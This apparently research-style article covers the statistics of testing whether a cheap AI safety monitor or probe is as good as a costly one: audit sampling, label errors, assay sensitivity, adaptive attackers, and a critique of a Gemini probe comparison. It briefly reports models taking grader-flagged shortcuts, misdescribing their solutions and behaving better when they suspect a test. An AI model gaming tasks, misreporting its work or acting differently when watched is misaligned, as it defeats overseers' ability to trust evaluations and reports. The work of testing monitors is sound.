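If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would have to read more than 15 million conversations from ordinary traffic to find 1,546 harmful ones. Tests therefore rely on harmful transcripts from past incidents, or on ones that people or AI models write for the purpose. These sources can provide enough cases, but the cases may not resemble what attackers will send.

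The developer can still use ordinary traffic to test the result, by having people read a random sample of the conversations that the cheap check passed and count the harmful ones. Finding none would not by itself show that the check misses almost nothing.

If an audit of *n* sampled conversations finds no harmful ones, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the harmful share is about 3/*n*, by the rule of three. A share of 3/*n* would produce a sample with no harmful conversations about 5% of the time, because it approximately solves (1 − share)ⁿ = 0.05. Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

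If auditors read 3,000 conversations that the check passed and find none harmful, the upper limit on the harmful share is 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million. If only 100 in a million conversations were harmful to begin with, a check that never flagged anything would still pass this audit 74% of the time. To show that no more than 10 in a million passed conversations are harmful, the auditors would have to read 300,000 and find no harmful ones.

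The limit depends on the size of the audit as much as the quality of the check. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit after reading 3,000 conversations and finding no harm rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

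A developer comparing two checks on real traffic can reduce the labeling by running both on the same conversations and having people label only those that at least one check flags. The total number of harmful conversations is unknown, but it is the same for both checks, so the ratio of the harmful conversations they caught equals the ratio of their detection rates. The method can't give either check's miss rate, because nobody labels the harmful conversations that both checks passed. It also requires a lot of traffic. In a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, the checks would disagree on only about 10 of the harmful ones.

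### Sampling weighted by score

Auditors can find more harmful conversations with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious ones at a higher rate. They then have to correct for the uneven sampling, which they can do exactly if they know each conversation's probability of being chosen.

Suppose the cheap check passed a million conversations, and a separate score marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. The auditors have time to read 3,000, so they randomly choose 2,000 from the suspicious group and 1,000 from the remaining 990,000. Each suspicious conversation they read then represents 5, and each of the others represents 990. If they find 16 harmful conversations in the suspicious group and none in the other, they estimate that 16 × 5 = 80 of the million are harmful. Without this weighting, they would extrapolate from 16 in 3,000 and estimate more than 5,000. If there really were 80, a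 simple random audit of the same size would probably have found none.

Pinterest has used a system like this every day for more than a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that favoring items with high risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Meta also samples more heavily where it expects more violations, but says that the rarest kinds still require very large samples.

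The correction works even when the risk score is poor. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. The estimates are correct on average only if every item has some chance of selection, so their system gives even the lowest-scoring content a small chance.

Favoring high-scoring items too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In the same simulation, choosing items in proportion to the risk score made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Choosing them in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as choosing them in proportion to the score itself. With the fourth power, auditors read very few low-scoring items, so each one represents many unread items, and finding a single harmful one changes the estimate sharply.

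For a monitor, the worst surprises are likely to be in the low-scoring group. In the example above, the auditors found no harm in 1,000 of the 990,000 ordinary conversations, but by the rule of three, up to 2,970 of the 990,000 could still be harmful. Finding one harmful conversation in that sample would have raised the estimate from 80 to 1,070. If the auditors used the cheap check's score to choose what to read, they would spend most of their labels on conversations it had already flagged as suspicious and few on attacks it cannot detect. The costly check's score is a better guide, although any attack that both checks rate as harmless will remain hard to find.

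*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this weighting with a second safeguard. The method divides the cases into groups, gives each group the same share of the labels as it has of the traffic, and favors likely errors only within each group. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave as precise an estimate as roughly 900 random ones. Most of the other gains were much smaller. On a set of breast cancer cases, weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the score predicted errors poorly, but the combined method did better than random sampling.

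When a harm is rare, labelling errors can also outnumber the real cases. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. With one harmful conversation in 10,000, the same labeller would report about ten false cases for every real one. Having people reread everything the model labels as harmful is safer than subtracting the expected number of false cases, because when false cases make up most of the total, a small mistake in the labeller's estimated error rate can greatly change the result. At these rates, rereading is affordable.

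### Near-copies and choices made on the test set

The planning formula assumes that the transcripts are independent and that the developer chose a single test in advance. If either assumption fails, a large test set can provide much less evidence than its size suggests.

Consider again the 1,000 harmful transcripts that consist of 20 versions of each of 50 attacks. If *k* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between results on versions of the same attack, the effective number of transcripts is:

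effective number = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 transcripts provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. In the main example, where the cheap check was 2.0 points worse, the 90% interval would widen from [−3.6, −0.4] to about [−7.3, +3.3] points, so the check could no longer be called non-inferior at a margin of 5. Writing more versions of the same 50 attacks would hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would provide no more information than 100 independent transcripts. The developer needs more attacks, and should calculate the standard error from the results for whole attacks.

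Choosing a threshold on the test set makes the measured detection rate too high, because a developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best will pick one that happens to suit that particular set. The same happens with training seeds, the random numbers that determine a probe's starting point and the order of its training data. If the developer trains ten probes with different seeds, tests them all and reports the best, the chance of a false claim can rise well above 5%.

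Random choices can matter as much as the choice of method. Singh compared two ways of compressing a model, both of which use a small random sample of text to adjust it, and repeated the comparison with five samples. In 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. In one case, the first method was 2.2 points ahead with one sample and 2.3 points behind with another. On MMLU, changing the sample changed accuracy by more than the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so adding questions would not have solved the problem.

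The remedy is to choose the seed and threshold on separate transcripts and then run the final test once. The result supports a claim about that probe only. A developer who plans to retrain the probe every month needs a claim about the training method, so they have to test probes trained with several seeds and include the variation between them in the confidence interval.

The rule that software uses to read a check's verdict also needs to be chosen in advance. On one set of math problems, Singh found that changing the rule for extracting a model's final answer raised its measured accuracy from 23% to 57%, even though the model's outputs were the same. A bad extraction rule could lower the measured accuracy of a prompted monitor that gives its verdict in words by as much, and a probe, which returns a number, would then look good by comparison.

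### Repeated looks and many kinds of harm

A developer who tests after every 200 transcripts and stops at the first success has several chances to pass a check by luck. With five such tests, each at the 5% level, a cheaper check that is worse by exactly the margin will pass about 13% of the time. To prevent this, the developer can fix the number of transcripts in advance and test once, or use a stricter level for each test. For five tests, a level of about 1.7% each keeps the overall false-pass rate at 5%.

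Once a check is in use, it is hard to avoid testing its performance repeatedly as results come in. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to methods that control false alarms across many continuing tests, however often someone looks at the results. But the paper's test for a decline in performance starts from the assumption that any loss is within the acceptable limit. With few labels, the test usually fails to reject that assumption, and the model stays in use. This may be reasonable for a model already shown to work well, but a test of a cheaper check that hasn't been should assume the loss is too large until the data show otherwise.

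Testing many kinds of harm raises a similar problem if the developer can choose which results to use. The FDA warns that analysing more outcomes in a trial makes a false conclusion about at least one of them more likely, unless the analysis adjusts for this. Suppose a cheap check is worse by exactly the margin on each of 20 kinds of harm, and the developer plans to use it wherever it passes. If the tests are independent and each uses a 5% significance level, the check has a 64% chance of passing at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer can test each kind at the 0.25% level. With a 2-point margin, this raises the number of transcripts needed for each kind from 1,546 to about 3,330.

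No correction for multiple tests is necessary if the check has to pass on *every* kind of harm before the developer uses it at all. A check that is unacceptably worse on one kind would still have to pass the test for that kind, which is the same reason TOST needs no correction. The FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints likewise requires no correction when a drug must show a benefit on all of its main outcomes.

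Requiring a cheap check to pass a separate test for each kind of harm makes a good check more likely to fail. With a 2-point margin and 1,546 transcripts for each of five kinds of harm, a cheap check that is as good as the costly one on all five has an 80% chance of passing each test but only a 33% chance of passing them all. Raising that 33% to 80% takes 2,814 transcripts of each kind, or about 14,000 in total, nine times as many as a single test of the average across harms. With a 5-point margin, the total falls to about 2,300. A developer who can't collect 14,000 transcripts can use the 2-point margin only for the harms that justify it, or combine kinds of harm that attackers carry out in much the same way, as long as they make these decisions before seeing the results.

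## Whether the test could have revealed a difference

Blatant cases, wrong labels and outdated transcripts can all make two checks look more alike than they are. Adding more cases of the same sort narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this bias.

### Why carelessness helps

Suppose the cheap check's true detection rate is 10 points below the costly check's, and careless testing corrupts enough data to halve the measured gap to 5 points. Someone trying to prove that the costly check is *better* would find it harder, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But a developer trying to prove that the cheap check is non-inferior at a margin of 6 points would find it easier, because the measured gap is now smaller than the margin. In the extreme case, a software bug sends every transcript to the cheap check twice, once under each check's name, and the two checks appear identical.

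With a non-inferiority test, researchers no longer gain from running a small test, but they can still gain from running a bad one. EMA describes this incentive as a crucial difference from superiority tests. Its draft guideline uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to detect a difference between two treatments if there is one. Even haphazard defects can bias the estimate, usually by an amount nobody can work out afterwards, so a comparison may be uninterpretable if its assay sensitivity is in doubt.

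Missing verdicts are a common reason a test fails to reveal a difference. Suppose the costly check catches 900 of 1,000 harmful transcripts. The cheap check catches 840 and returns no verdict on 60 that are too long for it, 54 of which the costly check caught. If the tester drops those 60 from both scores, the costly check catches 846 of the remaining 940 and the cheap check catches 840, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. In use, a transcript with no verdict gets through, so the cheap check's detection rate is 84% against the costly check's 90%, a gap of 6 points.

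A bias that makes the two checks look more alike does no harm to a non-inferiority claim if the cheap check is better, because it only hides some of that check's advantage. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which check is better. EMA expects statistical methods to be chosen on the assumption that the new treatment is worse, since a false claim is most likely in that case.

### Cases that are too easy or too hard

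Suppose 950 of 1,000 harmful transcripts are so blatant that both checks catch them all. Of the other 50, the costly check catches 40 and the cheap check catches 20. The cheap check catches half as many of the hard cases, but its overall detection rate is 97%, against 99% for the costly check. If the costly check caught 22 hard cases that the cheap check missed, and the cheap check caught 2 that the costly check missed, the 90% interval for the difference in detection rates runs from about −2.8 to −1.2 percentage points, so the cheap check is non-inferior at a margin of 3 points.

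If the cheap check loses 40 points on hard cases and none on easy ones, it will pass at that margin in any large enough test where fewer than 7.5% of the cases are hard. A developer could therefore make almost any check pass by adding easy transcripts. Adding them also reduces the share of discordant cases, so the planning formula would give a smaller sample size and the test would look more efficient.

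EMA allows a company running an equivalence trial to choose patients in whom a difference would show more clearly, provided the choice doesn't itself change the difference. For monitors, that means favoring hard transcripts without using either check to decide which are hard. If the developer picked transcripts that the costly check had missed, the costly check would score zero and any replacement would look good. The time an expert took to spot the harm would be a fairer measure of difficulty.

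Two checks can also look alike because both are nearly useless. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gave nine language models short exchanges in which an assistant states a customer's personal detail, such as a delivery address. The models had to decide whether the detail had leaked from another customer's record. Xu scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of harmless cases passed, so guessing gives 50%. In the most obvious version, the leaked value was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that looked up the possible values for each field got every case right. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

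Given enough cases, two monitors that each scored 55% on this task would pass an equivalence test at any margin, even though the short program would beat both by 45 points. The program's score proves that the transcripts contained enough evidence to do better. Without it, a tester who saw two low scores might conclude that the task was impossible.

Some versions of the task really were impossible. Xu uses a standard result that puts a ceiling on any monitor that reads a single transcript:

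balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the harmful transcripts as a group differ from the harmless ones. It is 0 if the two groups are statistically identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When the leaked value was just as plausible as the customer's own, TV was 0 and all nine models scored about 50%, which is the best possible score in that case.

The ceiling also limits how far apart two checks can be. If TV is 0.08, a perfect monitor scores 54% and a coin toss scores 50%, so at a margin of 5 points the coin toss is non-inferior to the perfect monitor. Testers rarely know TV for real transcripts, but they can construct some cases where it is known, as Xu did.

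Poor instructions for the costly check can also hide a difference. Xu added one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the stated value was the right kind of thing for the field. The average score for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A cheap check that scored 57% would be within 2 points of the average monitor before that change and almost 27 points behind it afterwards. Similarly, a drug company could make a new drug look as good as the established one by giving the established one at too low a dose. The developer should therefore put as much work into the costly check's prompt and threshold as into the cheap check's, even though they hope to retire the costly check.

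Test cases may also contain an accidental clue that makes them easier than they look. An earlier version of Xu's test used pairs of values written by hand. The leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where a comparison made sense, so a monitor could beat chance by flagging large numbers. Two leading language models had reviewed all 40 topics and found nothing wrong. Correcting the problem overturned three of Xu's findings, including one in which models given the customer's true record had seemed to reach 90% but actually averaged 68.2%.

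A developer who has one AI model write all the harmful transcripts runs a similar risk. Both checks may learn to recognise that model's style, and both will then score well without detecting much harm.

### Wrong reference labels

Suppose a labeller reviews 20,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and labels 95% of each kind correctly. The costly check detects 90% of harmful transcripts and the cheap check 80%, and both have a false alarm rate of 4%. The labeller's mistakes are unrelated to either check's results.

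| | Transcripts | Costly check flags | Cheap check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled harmful | 950 | 855 | 760 |
| Harmless, labelled harmful | 950 | 38 | 38 |
| All labelled harmful | 1,900 | 893 (47%) | 798 (42%) |

Half of the transcripts labelled harmful are actually harmless, and the two checks perform identically on that half, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to a measured gap of 5. If only 2% of the transcripts were harmful instead of 5%, the same labeller would reduce the measured gap to 2.8 points, and a large enough test would show non-inferiority at a margin of 5 points.

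A margin on the ratio of miss rates offers even less protection. The cheap check's true miss rate on harmful transcripts is 20%, against 10% for the costly one, a ratio of 2. On the labeller's set the rates are 58% and 53%, a ratio of 1.09, so the cheap check would pass with a limit of 1.2.

Harmless transcripts labelled harmful account for most of the shrinkage in the gap. The labeller also missed 50 harmful transcripts, but these are excluded from the detection rate at random, so they don't change the gap. If people reread everything labelled harmful and removed nine-tenths of the wrong labels, the gap would return to 9.1 points.

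Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for labelling errors with statistics instead. They want to certify that a language model fails less often than some limit, using a second model as the judge of each answer. People label a small sample, which gives estimates of *t*, the share of true failures that the judge flags, and *f*, the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The judge's measured failure rate is then:

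measured rate = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × true rate

With *t* at 90% and *f* at 10%, a system that truly fails 5% of the time appears to fail 14% of the time. The formula also implies that, if the judge is equally reliable on two systems, the measured gap between them is (*t* − *f*) times the true one. If a judge with these rates marks the verdicts of two monitors right or wrong, a 10-point gap in the monitors' error rates will appear as 8 points. Dividing by 0.8 restores the gap but also widens the confidence interval by a quarter, so the developer needs about 56% more cases to get the same precision.

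The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *t* and *f*, so Feng and colleagues build the uncertainty in those estimates into the pass mark. In the example with a 5% limit, if the judge labels 10,000 answers and people label 50 failures and 50 good answers, their formula requires a measured rate below about 7.3%. Since the judge wrongly flags 10% of good answers, even a system that never failed would be unlikely to pass. With 1,000 human labels of each kind, the pass mark rises to 12.4%, which is the rate the judge would measure for a system with a true failure rate of about 3%. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the method kept wrong certifications near the intended 5%. It beat a test on the human labels alone only when the judge was good enough.

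They also assume that the human labels are correct and that the judge is equally reliable on every type of case. The second assumption is doubtful for monitors, because a judge may well be worst at recognising subtle harm, where the cheap check is also most likely to fail, so the developer would have to estimate *t* and *f* separately for subtle and blatant cases.

### When the costly check supplies the labels

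Using the costly check's existing verdicts as the truth gives that check a score of 100% by definition and counts every disagreement against the cheap check. In the earlier example with 100 harmful transcripts, the costly check caught 90 and the cheap check 84, with 81 in common. Against the costly check's verdicts, the cheap check catches 81 out of 90 and appears to be 10 points worse instead of 6. The 3 harmful transcripts that only the cheap check caught count as false alarms, and the 7 that both missed count as correct passes.

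On ordinary traffic, high agreement with the costly check's flags can hide a serious failure, even though measuring agreement this way looks like a bias against the replacement that a cautious developer might accept. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and the costly check catches 90 of them with a 5% false alarm rate. It flags about 50,000 conversations, nearly all harmless. A cheap check that agreed with 99.8% of those flags could still have missed all 90 of the harmful ones.

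Agreement between the two checks is even weaker evidence if the developer trained the cheap check on the costly check's verdicts, because the cheap check will have learned to copy the costly one's mistakes too. The labels should come from people, or from a process that shares no model with either check, and the labellers shouldn't see either check's verdicts.

Human labellers can be wrong too, especially when they rely on an AI agent's description of its own work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first thought an automated grader's verdicts of cheating were bugs, because the Anthropic model Fable 5.2 sounded honest about what it had done. After looking more closely, peralice found that the model had misdescribed its solutions.

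### Test cases unlike those in use

A developer who says that the cheap check is nearly as good as the costly one is relying on earlier tests that showed the costly check works. Those tests used other transcripts and perhaps another AI model. The constancy assumption is that the costly check works as well on the present cases as it did in those tests.

Suppose the costly check detected 90% of harmful transcripts when the developer adopted it but detects only 60% of this year's. A cheap check that detects 57% may pass at a margin of 5 points. The comparison is accurate, but anyone who thinks the costly check still detects 90% will greatly overestimate the cheap one. EMA warns that the margin may no longer be appropriate if the established drug performs differently from what the company assumed, and asks for a stricter margin when the company expects such a change.

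Constancy may not hold for AI monitors. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A costly check that reads an agent's written reasoning could therefore lose much of its value even if nobody changes the check.

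Length is another common shift. The Gemini researchers found that probes trained on short inputs could fail on long ones, and prompted models can have the same problem. In one of Xu's experiments, seven models were given two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing them. As the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, five of the models held steady or improved, while the other two lost up to 39 points. The average declined smoothly, a pattern that none of the individual models followed. Two of these models could be equivalent on short sessions but differ widely on long ones.

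The kind of harm matters as much. With the same help, GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but 50%, no better than guessing, on sycophancy, where a model's answer follows the user's stated opinion.

Another problem is that some AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

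*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses further evidence of this from Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

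When an agent misbehaves less often in tests, comparing monitors takes more runs. Collecting 1,546 harmful transcripts takes about 4,500 runs if the agent misbehaves in 34% of them, and about 22,000 if it misbehaves in 7%. The remaining misbehavior may also be atypical. An agent that holds back whenever it suspects a test will produce harmful transcripts only on tasks where it didn't suspect one or didn't regard its actions as wrong. Nobody knows whether these transcripts are easier or harder to detect than those from real use, so it isn't safe to assume that two checks that perform equally well on them will also do so elsewhere.

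### Opponents who adapt

Attackers adapt to the monitor they face, so even a perfect sample of last year's attacks shows only how attackers behaved against a different check. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the testers generated the attacks. A 2-point difference between two checks means little if a different choice of attacks could change either result by 20 points.

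The choice of test cases can also favor one check. Testers who play attackers have usually practiced against the costly check, because it is already in use, and a company's records of past incidents contain attacks that it failed to stop. Such cases are unusually hard for the costly check but not for the cheap one. The cheap check could match or beat the costly check on them, then do much worse once attackers target it.

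This bias is more dangerous than random error because it can produce a false claim of superiority as well as non-inferiority. The remedy is to give separate teams the same time and resources to work against each check, and to compare how often they succeed. With a 90% detection rate and a 2-point margin, an unpaired comparison would need about 2,800 independent attempts against each check, which is a lot to ask of skilled people. A smaller exercise could still rule out a large loss in detection.

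### Adding a check that ought to fail

The most direct way to find out whether a test can reveal a difference is to include a check that the developer knows is unacceptably worse than the costly one. If that check also passes, then passing the test is no evidence that the cheap check is as good as the costly one.

Such a check can be made by discarding a tenth of the costly check's flags at random. If the costly check detects 90% of harmful transcripts, the weakened version detects 81%, a loss of 9 points. With the 95%-accurate labeller described above, the measured loss would be 4.7 points, so the weakened version could pass at a margin of 5, which would expose the bad labels. The same control would also catch the bug that sends every transcript to a single check.

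Random discarding can't reveal that the cases are too easy. If every transcript is blatant, the costly check catches all of them, the weakened version catches 90%, and the test appears to work perfectly, even though a small, poor model might have caught all of them too. The developer therefore needs another control that is weak in the way a cheap check is likely to be weak, such as a much smaller language model, or a probe trained on a fraction of the examples or without one kind of harm. If this control ties with the costly check, the cases are probably too easy.

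The control may also be stronger than the developer thought, so there should be evidence of its weakness from outside the test. An old check that the company retired for missing real incidents would be a good control.

The control should be worse than the costly check by only moderately more than the margin, *m*. A check that catches almost nothing will fail nearly any labelled test, so its failure doesn't show that the test could detect a loss of 6 or 8 points. A small test also fails good checks as well as bad ones, so the control's whole confidence interval should lie below −*m*. If the margin is 5 points and the control is 10 points worse than the costly check and disagrees with it on 14% of cases, an 80% chance of this result requires about 320 transcripts.

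### A no-check arm and a second look at the costly check

In medicine, the best design assigns patients to three groups, which receive the new drug, the established drug or a placebo. The EMA explains that comparing the established drug with placebo directly tests assay sensitivity, the trial's ability to detect a difference, because the established drug should beat placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. A placebo group is often unethical, but a monitoring team can create the equivalent by simulating attacks in an isolated environment with no monitor running.

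A no-check arm is trivial on a set of labelled transcripts, because it catches nothing. It becomes informative when the test measures whether attacks succeed against the whole system. Suppose the team makes 1,000 simulated attacks under each arrangement, and 12 succeed with no monitor, 2 with the costly check, and 6 with the cheap check. The cheap check allows three times as many successes as the costly one, but it easily passes at a margin of 2 percentage points because the difference is only 0.4 points. Having no monitor would also pass, since it is only 1 point worse than the costly check. The other safeguards stopped almost every attack, so the test could not have shown a difference as large as the margin. The team needs either a much smaller margin or attacks that get past the other safeguards more often.

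The developer should also run the costly check again on both the old test set and the new one, to verify that it performs as it did before. The old set shows whether the check itself has changed, perhaps because its supplier updated the underlying model or someone edited the prompt, and the new set shows whether the cases have changed. If the costly check still detects 90% of the old set but only 70% of the new one, the new cases are harder, or the monitored model has become harder to watch. In either case, the developer can no longer cite the old 90% to support the replacement, though harder cases may make the test better at separating the two checks.

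When a drug trial has no placebo group, EMA asks the company to compare the established drug's results with those in the earlier trials. The company must also compare the patients' characteristics, the departures from the protocol and the amount of missing data. The equivalents for a monitor would be transcript length, language, type of task and the share of cases with no verdict. The company has to plan this assessment in the protocol. A developer should do the same, and should state in advance which controls must fail and that the result is void if they don't.

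If assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start and a placebo group isn't feasible, EMA says the only option may be a superiority trial. Random errors make superiority harder to show, so a cheap check that beats the costly one has done so despite them. A developer who can't find hard cases or trustworthy labels could require the cheap check to beat the costly one, as long as the test cases don't over-represent the costly check's known weaknesses.

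### Replaying recorded transcripts

A monitoring team can run the same recorded transcript through the costly check, the cheap check, both weakened controls and any check developed later, whereas doctors can seldom give one patient every treatment for the same episode of illness. If a label is wrong, the team can correct it and recalculate every result.

The extra arms are often cheap. Xu's experiments made about 27,000 calls to language models and cost around $6. Long agent transcripts cost far more to process. However, the weakened version made by discarding flags costs nothing, because the costly check's verdicts already exist. A probe needs activations as well as text, so the team has to store the activations or run the transcript through the original model again.

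Replay can't show what would have happened after a different verdict. If the costly check stopped an agent at step 40, the recording ends there, so replay can't show whether the cheap check would have flagged step 45. If the agent finished its work, replay can show at which step each check would have raised the alarm, but not whether anyone would have responded in time. It also can't show how an attacker, or the monitored agent, would have behaved with the other check in place. Answering these questions requires live trials in which each check controls the system.

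Some harms can't be detected from a single transcript. Detecting whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests it is being watched requires comparing two runs, and so did detecting the hardest leaks in Xu's study. Monitors that only imagined a second run averaged 50.4%. When Xu actually reran the request with another customer's data changed, and gave the monitors a rule for comparing the results, they averaged 90.0%. Replaying single transcripts would not have revealed that difference, however many were used, and two checks that each read one run at a time would have tied at chance. Xu acknowledges that rerunning the system also has a limit, since a system that can detect a probe may behave well during it.

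## What published comparisons of AI monitors show

AI developers have published several tests of cheap monitors against costly ones, and they usually conclude that the cheap one is comparable or competitive. The main comparisons don't state how large a loss in detection would still count as comparable, so they aren't non-inferiority tests. However, they report enough data to estimate how much detection the cheap monitor gains or loses. It detects some kinds of attack at least as well as the costly one, but on others it falls short by far more than most developers would accept.

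### Google's probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash

The most detailed comparison is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Google DeepMind researchers trained probes on activations from Gemini's middle layer to catch people asking it for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with language models given written instructions on what to flag, and conclude that their best probes perform comparably to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

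The probe selected for further experiments gives each token a score and a weight, takes the weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, and outputs the highest average. A short harmful request can therefore stand out even in an input of nearly a million tokens. A simpler probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long inputs.

The table compares the selected probe with Flash on the five kinds of attack in the test. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's error rates and case counts and are not in the paper itself.

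| Kind of attack | Cases | Flash misses | Probe misses | Change in detection with the probe, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 431 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0 (−3.7 to +3.7) |
| Requests hidden in long inputs | 231 | 6.1% | 3.0% | +3.0 (−0.8 to +6.8) |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 259 | 13.5% | 26.3% | −12.7 (−19.5 to −6.0) |
| Known jailbreaks | 17,108 | 8.7% | 2.4% | +6.3 (+3.3 to +9.4) |
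| Requests rewritten as stories | 431 | 20.6% | 42.5% | −21.8 (−27.8 to −15.8) |

Some of the case counts are inferred. The paper lists only a total of 320 multi-turn test conversations, but its percentages fit 259 attacks and 61 harmless conversations. The counts for short requests and long inputs were inferred the same way. The intervals treat the two checks' verdicts as independent, because the paper doesn't report how often the checks disagreed. A paired calculation would probably give narrower intervals.

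The 17,108 jailbreak prompts are near-copies because the researchers applied the same list of known jailbreaks to each short request, producing about 40 versions of each. The interval in the table is therefore calculated as if there were 431 independent cases, and the probe's advantage is still clear.

With a margin of 5 points on each kind of attack, the probe would pass on short requests, long inputs and known jailbreaks. It would fail on multi-turn conversations and stories. More data of the same kind would be unlikely to change those two failures, because even the favorable end of each interval is a loss of more than 5 points.

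Both checks missed 8.6% of the 431 short requests, but with a sample that small the probe could still be almost 4 percentage points worse, so it would not pass a test with a 3-point margin. If the two checks' misses were unrelated, a test with that margin would need about 1,080 requests to have an 80% chance of success.

The multi-turn result is probably due to the probe's training data, which contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones. A probe trained on more multi-turn attacks might well do better, but it would need its own test.

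The comparison has assay sensitivity, because weak checks clearly failed it. The simple averaging probe missed 70% of the known jailbreaks, 63% of the multi-turn attacks and nearly all of the long attacks. Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper language model, missed 55% of the attacks in long inputs. These test sets could therefore reveal a large difference between two checks, and they revealed two such differences between the probe and Flash.

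The researchers put much more work into the probes than into the prompted models. They trained 100 versions of each probe design with different random seeds, and used an automated search called AlphaEvolve to generate about 2,500 more designs. For the prompted models, they compared nine prompts and kept the original because no other prompt reduced both misses and false alarms. This comparison partly answers the worry that a developer might leave the costly check poorly tuned. Any remaining imbalance favors the probes, so it can't explain the cases where they did worse.

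### What the error weights do

The claim that the probes are comparable is based on a weighted average of nine error rates, which was 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash. In the results table, a closely related probe has an error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro (2.21%), although the researchers write that it outperforms all the language models.

The weights are as follows:

- 50 for each of two false alarm rates on ordinary traffic, one for short prompts and one for long ones
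- 2 for each of two false alarm rates on harmless cybersecurity questions
- 5 for each of the five miss rates

Ordinary traffic has 100 of the 129 points of weight, and each kind of attack has 5, or about 4%. The probe's extra misses on multi-turn attacks, nearly 13 percentage points, therefore add only half a point to its weighted error. A fall of 1.3 points in false alarms on short ordinary prompts would offset that increase.

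The weights also imply how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. The false alarm rates on ordinary traffic have four times the total weight of the miss rates. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, weights in that proportion would make one missed attack count as much as 2,500 false alarms. That ratio may be reasonable when the missed attack is a request for help with a simple website scan, but it seems much too low for an attack on a hospital.

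The researchers first gave each miss rate a weight of 1 instead of 5, which makes a missed attack only 500 times as bad. They changed the weights after seeing very high miss rates, and published both sets of results. With the earlier weights, the probe's reported error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%. So the ranking of the two checks depended on a choice the researchers made partway through the project. The change counted against the probe, so it doesn't look like an attempt to improve the result.

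These totals are hard to reproduce. Recalculating them from the published error rates and stated weights gives about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash under the final weights, and about 1.6% for both under the earlier weights. It is unclear why the results differ. Under the final weights, the probe does worse than Flash in both the published and recalculated totals.

The two checks also had different false alarm rates. The probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and Flash flagged 0.3%, but on short harmless cybersecurity questions the probe flagged 7% and Flash 14%. Flash returned a verdict without a score, so it had no threshold to adjust.

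The earlier weights happen to give a fairer comparison, because they led to a stricter threshold for the probe. A probe of the same design then flagged 0.21% of short ordinary prompts, close to Flash's 0.25% before rounding. The miss rates were:

| Kind of attack | Flash misses | Probe misses, at a similar false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 9% | 17% |
| Requests hidden in long inputs | 6% | 10% |
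| Multi-turn conversations | 14% | 39% |
| Known jailbreaks | 9% | 8% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 21% | 70% |

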